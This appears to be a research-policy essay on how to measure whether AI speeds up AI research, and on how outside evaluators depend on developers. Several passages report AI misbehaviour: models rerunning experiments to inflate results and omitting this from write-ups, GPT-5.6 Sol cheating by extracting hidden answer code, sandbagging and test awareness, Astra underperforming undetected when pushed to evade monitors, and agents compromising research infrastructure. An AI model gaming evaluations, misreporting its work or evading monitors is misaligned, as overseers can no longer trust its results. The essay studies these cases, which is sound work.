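Time horizons mix research tasks with a lot of ordinary software work. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is closer to what an AI company's engineers do. It has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. The best AI agents at the time scored four times as high as people when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

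That gap has since closed on the RE-Bench tasks in METR's horizon suite, at least when METR scores them as pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts on four of the five tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed every attempt on three of those four and 86% on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Pass-or-fail scores on RE-Bench therefore no longer distinguish the best models well.

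OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether a model can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, using detailed rubrics written with the papers' authors. The best model at launch scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhD students reached 41% after 48 hours. PaperBench covers more of a research project than RE-Bench, but the papers already provide the ideas and results. As Chan and colleagues warn about tests drawn from public sources, the material can also end up in a later model's training data.

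Newer tests require original work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each (GPUs are the chips that train AI models) and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Generously assessed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gains, or 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed down training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

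Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so an evaluator who trusted the write-ups could have recorded two successes. The test also became less reliable within weeks, because newer models had probably read the benchmark paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the paper's method without acknowledging it. An evaluator who repeats the test needs a new paper each time.

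METR has also tried comparing people and models by cost, which matters for triggers with a cost limit, such as Anthropic's replacement clause. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on a person or a model buys the same improvement. The model is the better value only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% speed improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

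The six models METR tested could spend up to $10,000 per run and had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. These models are now several releases old. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on a budget version of the speedrun. Its strong result was a main reason METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

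Models do worse where the answer is a matter of judgement. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so this weakness limits what a long horizon on checkable tasks can prove.

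Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output as they would a colleague's work, and in October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

The November round again covered six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though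 the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An evaluator who compared them only on the index would have missed a large difference in how useful they are at Epoch. But Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks only partly represent Northgate's.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

These tests are expensive to build, and some stop being useful within months. In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity requires no tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. If a model gives each correct next token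 a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The first objection alone rules out perplexity as a test of potential speedup. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how well they run an experiment, and nobody has a formula to convert perplexity into research pace.

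### People alone, models alone, and both together

The scores so far are for models working alone, but most researchers who use AI work alongside it. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, models alone, and people working with models under rules set in advance about, for example, when a person may review the output or take over. If models alone do best, there is more room for automation, while if the joint teams do best, people are still contributing something.

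The time a joint human-AI team takes to finish a task is much closer to a measure of speedup than a benchmark score is. It includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing. It also counts partial help, such as when a model fails a ten-hour task but leaves a draft that saves someone six hours. A benchmark would score that attempt as zero. However, in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

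METR ran a small trial of this type in 2026. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked everyone to make a fine-tuning script run faster in eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

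Since nobody in the trial worked without AI, the 1.8 is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them roughly 2.7 times as fast, but the trial could not measure Opus 4.6's own speedup. Leaving out a group without AI did avoid a problem in METR's developer trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers in that trial refused to work without AI.

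A single script-optimisation task is a narrow sample of research, and the result depends on who takes part. An expert may gain less from a model than a beginner, or more if expertise helps them spot the model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues also note that trials are hard to compare over time when the participants differ. An evaluator could run a good trial with recruits from outside Northgate, but would still have to show that Northgate's researchers would gain as much.

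### From task length to research pace

Northgate's evaluator now has a curve with a 12-hour horizon, but needs several more steps of argument to conclude that the model could double the pace of research.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Is model access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes half of the test tasks that take people 12 hours | Timed tasks and well-elicited runs | Yes |
| It would do about as well on Northgate's own tasks | A sample of Northgate's real work | No |
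| It would save time after people have checked its output | A trial of people working with the model | No |
| The savings would cover enough of the job to double researchers' output | How Northgate's researchers spend their time | No |
| Double the output would mean double the pace of research | Northgate's computing budget and other bottlenecks | No |

The gap between models' performance on test tasks and on real ones is large. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons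 by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons, so the exact multiples are uncertain. But the conversion would have to be off by more than a factor of 30 to explain the difference.

Checking the model's work can use up the time it saves, even if the model does well. Suppose a Northgate researcher gives the model a 12-hour task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the model has failed, which happens half the time. If checking takes no time, the researcher spends six hours on average and the speedup is 2. If checking takes three hours, the average is nine hours and the speedup is 1.33. If it takes six hours, there is no speedup. A benchmark with automatic scoring leaves out this checking time, and also leaves out ways to save time, such as running the model several times or repairing a failed attempt instead of starting again.

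Task speedup may also overstate the gain in value. METR (2026) distinguishes speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, which depends on how useful a researcher's team or leadership would find the work. If a model produces ten charts in one hour that would take ten hours by hand, the speedup is 10. But if the researcher needed only two of the charts, that hour replaced only two hours of useful work.

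The step from some tasks to the whole job depends on how well one type of work can stand in for another. METR has a formula for the case where AI speeds up only coding:

$$U = \left[s\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-s)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

*U* is the overall gain in a researcher's output, *s* is the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for less other work. When *σ* is zero, every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally both before and after AI arrives.

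If Northgate's researchers used to spend half their time coding and the model makes coding four times as fast, *U* is 1.6 when *σ* is close to zero, 1.8 when it is 0.5, 2 when it is close to 1, and 2.5 when it is 2. So the same model, with the same test results, could fall short of a doubling or exceed it, depending on *σ*. METR does not know the right value of *σ* for AI research and calculates results for a range of values. Northgate could supply *s* from its records, but it probably does not know *σ* either.

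*U* covers only researchers' output, and the pace of research rises by less than that output if chips are short. Northgate's researchers may also already use last year's model, in which case a comparison with people working alone would overstate what the new model adds.

An evaluator can skip most of these steps if the model clearly falls short. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR drew on its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and did not need to estimate *σ* or count Anthropic's chips. It referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic's records for the broader question of how far AI had automated research at the company.

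## What does outside capability testing still depend on the developer for?

METR's September conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 drew partly on an interview with an Anthropic researcher, so even a check of what the model could do relied on its developer. Other outside checks in 2026 relied on developers for access to the model, evidence, or permission to publish.

### Which models have outsiders checked?

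Developers report their tests in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The May 2026 post on OpenAI's red line criticized GPT-5.5's card for listing no external evaluator for self-improvement. The criticism is accurate, since OpenAI itself ran all four tests the card describes in that category. The sentence ruling out the High level also names the wrong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, presumably a leftover from an earlier card.

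In June, OpenAI named an outside evaluator, METR, in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the self-improvement section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, again contains only OpenAI's own tests. The security company Irregular did test that model's hacking ability.

| Model | Outside check of research automation | What the evaluator had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
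| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, March to May | Private supplement to the risk report; answers to questions; METR's own earlier tests | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| GPT-5.5 | None in the system card | – | OpenAI ruled out High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR tested the model, June | Final version; raw reasoning text; OpenAI's own scores | No reliable time horizon; not capable of full automation |
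| Anthropic's models of 15 July | METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, August to October | Private risk report; extensive internal data | Risk low; early warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| GPT-6 Astra | None in the system card | – | Below OpenAI's mark for High on a debugging test |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR tested the model, September | The model; a questionnaire; an interview | Unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research |

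For Google, the outside check was METR's exercise of March to June 2026 on internal models at four companies.

Outsiders may still test a model whose system card has a gap. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models for their November update, and Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on its own work. But tests of a public model come too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Sixteen members of staff

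Anthropic ran out of tests that were hard enough for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Opus 4.5 system card lists a set of hard software problems, two internal suites of AI research tasks and a survey of staff who used the model. It covers these autonomy evaluations in about ten pages and third-party assessments in less than one.

By Opus 4.6, most of the tests had saturated: scores were too high for the tests to show that a model lacked the ability. With one experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold, where a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its finding that the model was below the research-automation threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

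METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail because Anthropic gave METR the questions. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic (an "L4") within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold even though its staff thought the model was almost as likely as not to reach it.

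Eleven people chose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed this out and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

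Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey, since nobody checks whether the others underestimated the model. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people who received follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the framing. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems, and the coarse answers a significant one. Its own trials of developer productivity also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

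METR's other main objection would apply even to a perfect survey. A model that cannot replace a researcher may still speed up research dramatically, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic's argument ruled out full automation but did not cover this case.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR was persuaded by its own test results and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A company doesn't have months of public use as evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR began the review on 6 March, after the release, and published it on 8 May. The conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview,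 a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

Anthropic published a sabotage report so that it would not rely on its capability judgement alone. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions of its own was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) also reviewed this report, in unredacted form. The report was a sensible precaution, but it does not establish whether the model meets a research-automation trigger, because a trustworthy model can still speed up research enough to meet one.

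For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again surveyed its staff, and added examples of where the model fell short of its research scientists and engineers. These examples are better evidence than the survey because one clear gap is enough to show that the model can't fully replace them. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic to choose the examples and describe them fairly.

### Tests that only the developer can run

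OpenAI has relied less on opinion, but three of its four tests for GPT-5.5 used its own code or research problems. One measured whether models could find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Such tests are realistic and hard to leak, which makes them better in some ways than public benchmarks, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

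One of the four tests consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the best of the three models compared scored 5.8%. By June, OpenAI had dropped the test because a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Impossible problems lower every model's score, so the low scores were weaker evidence than they seemed that the models were below the High level. OpenAI found and disclosed the fault itself, and an outsider with only the published score could not have found it.

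The replacement suite is easier to check because three of its five tests use public models, data or competitions. On the debugging test, which is still private, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs), compared with about 50% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes this as below its "indicative threshold" for High. OpenAI chose the bugs, ran the test and set the threshold.

### The right model, early enough

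An outside evaluator can run its own tests instead of relying on private ones, but the developer still has to supply the model. OpenAI gave METR (2026) far more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer gets. METR received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without some of the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

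Other evaluators have had to test versions that may not exactly match the final system. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated what OpenAI called a "representative checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, a saved version close to the final one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI then strengthened them, but AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The same mistake could spoil a test of research ability.

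Developers have security reasons for limiting early access. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which revealed vulnerabilities in its training and evaluation set-up. At first it restricted the model's use even among its own staff. Giving an outside body a powerful model with fewer safeguards creates another place where an incident can happen, and AISI has had one during testing.

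### Tools and computing budget

Good elicitation can also take a lot of compute. AISI gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits.

Suppose Northgate's evaluator allows 100 million tokens for each of six attempts at the 31 longest tasks in METR's old suite. The test would use up to 18.6 billion tokens, which would cost $93,000 at an invented price of $5 per million. Northgate can run the same test at cost, while a nonprofit would have to ask for free tokens or set a lower token limit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free tokens in the autumn, though METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

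The developer's staff know from daily use which prompts and tools suit a new model, whereas an evaluator may have only a week or two to find out. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex coding tool, which helps, but an evaluator can't tell whether such a guide leaves out a better method.

Developers can also fall short here without meaning to. In a 2024 review of its compliance with its own policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

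### Permission to publish

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

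In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review of the Opus 4.6 finding. It made no redactions, and it let METR announce from the start that a review was under way. That permission is a useful safeguard, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

For the reviews published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted extensively, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial but also partly about safety, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same, which is what research-automation triggers are supposed to guard against.

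A company's public report can still omit information that matters to readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a true factor above 2 was plausible. The public sentence matches the central estimate but doesn't show how close Anthropic thought it was to its threshold.

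### What the model does during the test

A model can also distort its own result. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
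|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely partly on the developer's own results because the independent measurement failed.

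The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, so an evaluator could mistake a capable model for a weak one. Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell when it is being tested, and the latest models often suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

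The 96% figure measures suspicion, which may not change what a model does. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect on behaviour, using tools that inspect a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider can't correct the test results.

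Figures on test awareness are also hard to compare. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 22.1% of samples according to one OpenAI card and 43% according to the next, presumably because the tests or checkpoints differed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16%, which might mean that it recognized fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of those it recognized.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 provides some reassuring evidence on sandbagging. The model had an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions, but it scored 99.6%. However, in 52% of the samples it showed signs of suspecting an alignment test, and it sometimes identified the test as one for sandbagging. A model that recognises a sandbagging test might behave differently in an ordinary test of research skill.

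OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But an evaluator can no longer conclude that the model performed as well as it could just because its chain of thought contains nothing suspicious. Fine-tuning the model on the task can sometimes reveal a hidden ability, but the evaluator usually needs the developer's help to do it.

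METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened through a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

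### How to pass without lying

Northgate could exploit any of these dependencies while making only true statements.

| What Northgate does | What it can truthfully say | What readers would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a version from two months before the end of training | "Outside experts tested a pre-release version" | The final version is much better at research |
| Invites the evaluator after staff have used the model for four months | "An independent test confirmed our finding" | A stronger successor is already at work |
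| Limits the evaluator to an ordinary customer's token budget | "The evaluator ran its full suite" | Staff use 50 times as many tokens per task |
| Gives staff a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%" | "No respondent thought the trigger had been met" | Several thought it nearly had been |
| Vetoes one of two reviews | "The published review agrees with us" | The other review did not |

None of the real cases above shows a developer doing any of this deliberately, but current outside review does little to prevent it. After piloting a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process.

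If Northgate submits a weak version and later releases the strong one, the evaluator can repeat the test and notice the jump. This doesn't work if Northgate keeps the strong model for its own staff. The evaluator can detect a tight token limit if scores are still rising when the budget runs out. Late testing is harder to detect, because the evaluator can't tell from the model's answers when Northgate's researchers started using it.

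## What internal data would show a realized speedup?

Northgate's usage logs would show when its researchers started using a model, how often they use it and for how long, but not whether the research went faster. Finding that out requires tracing the effects of AI use on completed tasks, then on researchers' productivity, and finally on the rate of AI progress. Much of the use now comes from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor.

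| Link | What to measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Tokens, spending, hours that agents run, agents running at once | The company |
| Tasks completed | Success by length and type of task; how often people step in | The company, in agent transcripts and code records |
| Researcher productivity | Code and experiments per person; time saved in a trial; staff estimates | The company, though an outside body could run the trial or survey |
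| Rate of AI progress | Gain in capability from one model to the next, compared with growth in computing power and staff | Anyone can score public models; the company holds the scores of unreleased ones and the computing and staffing records |

A large gain at one link can become a small gain at the next.

### Two calculations

Suppose AI makes 60% of Northgate's research work ten times as fast and does nothing for the other 40%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 days for the unchanged part and six for the rest. The whole project goes 100/46 times as fast, or about 2.2. If *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *g* is how many times faster that share becomes, the overall speedup is

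$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/g}$$

Even if the 60% took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5x. METR's formula for a researcher's output gives the same answer when *σ* is zero.

The 60% must be the share of time the work took before AI. After the speedup, that work takes only six days out of 46, or 13%. An auditor who put the 13% from this year's time records into the formula would get a speedup of 1.13 instead of 2.2. Northgate therefore needs time records from before its staff relied on AI, and it can't create them now.

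The second calculation relates research to AI progress. By Anthropic's numbers, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one, and because the gains multiply, that requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which means algorithmic progress has to run at three times its normal pace.

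Northgate falls short when the two calculations are combined. Its researchers work 2.2 times as fast, but a shortage of chips for experiments could easily keep algorithmic progress from speeding up by the same factor. Even if it did speed up that much, compute growth would stay at its normal pace. Algorithmic progress and compute growth contribute equally in Anthropic's numbers, so the overall pace would be their average, (2.2 + 1)/2, or 1.6 times normal. Northgate could reach nearly the same pace, 1.5 times normal, without any help from AI if its compute grew ninefold in a year instead of threefold.

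### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published figures for the first three links and has started to report on the fourth. The first instalment of its *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once, including subagents that other agents had started.

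OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All types of work grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which matters for the first calculation because planning belongs to the part of the job that AI still barely does.

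OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, based on OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. However, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, so the figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved.

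For the productivity link, OpenAI reported that researchers were contributing code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It noted that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents. As less formal evidence, OpenAI reported that researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and it knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. Fewer people also came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them.

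The same report gives a good reason not to read too much into a count of experiments, which does not separate attempts to build a better model from safety and security work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with new restrictions. From then until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

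OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone tracking only the newest model could have mistaken this shift for a collapse in research.

OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not convert the figures into a speedup. It wrote that many people at the company had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the individual metrics. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' effort and become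 the bottleneck.

The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

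A Northgate researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so $2,400 of AI a day would add 60%. But $2,400 is what a customer would pay, not what the AI costs OpenAI, and a company with plenty of chips may let its staff try things that are not worth the list price.

OpenAI groups its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are agent use, its cost relative to human labour, and how researchers allocate their time. Process covers research activity and researchers' own views on using AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and a capability index called OpenAI ECI, named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Researchers produce code and experiments in order to build a better model, so only the index measures the last link of the chain, the model's capability.

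### Why 3.1 agent-workdays do not mean threefold research

The agent-workdays figure, which got the most attention, measures how long OpenAI's agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human workday, spread over agents that can run at the same time. The figure is easy to misread as a measure of output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents "produce more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers work.

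An agent adds one agent-workday whether it spends eight hours watching a training run and finds nothing wrong or spends eight hours on a hopeless approach. The watching may be useful, but it would not have taken a person eight hours of full attention, and someone may have had to spend extra time checking the failed attempt.

Running time can also understate what agents do. If an agent takes 15 minutes to finish a task that would take a person four hours, it adds only 0.03 agent-workdays. If Northgate's next model did every task in half the time, the company's figure would drop from 3.1 to 1.55, even though researchers would be getting the same work sooner. So 3.1 is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the speedup.

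If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much labour as its researchers alone provide. But research would go 4.1 times as fast only if the agents could help with every part of the job and the computing power for experiments grew to match. The agents do almost no high-level planning, so they cannot relieve a shortage of good plans.

### Anthropic and Google

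Anthropic's ratio is higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic's figure compares interactive agents with employees, while OpenAI's covers only the research organisation and includes agents that other agents have started. The difference between the ratios therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had automated twice as much as OpenAI.

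Wilmers and colleagues also have evidence about output. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. When they followed the same employees over time, output rose as those employees adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, because the heavy users might have been more productive all along. It is still weaker than a randomized trial, because an employee might adopt a tool just when a suitable project comes along. Some of the extra code might also be of little use.

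The study found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anyone who did would have to be twice as productive for the rest of the week to break even. Staff have responded by monitoring the agents and building tools that show what they are doing, which the study calls "meta-work". If Northgate counted this as research time, its records would show researchers as busy as ever but not how much their jobs had changed.

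In September, Anthropic also announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The speedup this implies depends on what "leads" means. If that work took 26% of researchers' time before AI and now takes none, the formula would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, plus any gain from AI's contribution to the other 74%. If researchers still spend hours checking the work that Claude leads, the gain is smaller.

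For the last link, the best evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

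Including the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. These scores also make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue this from public models alone.

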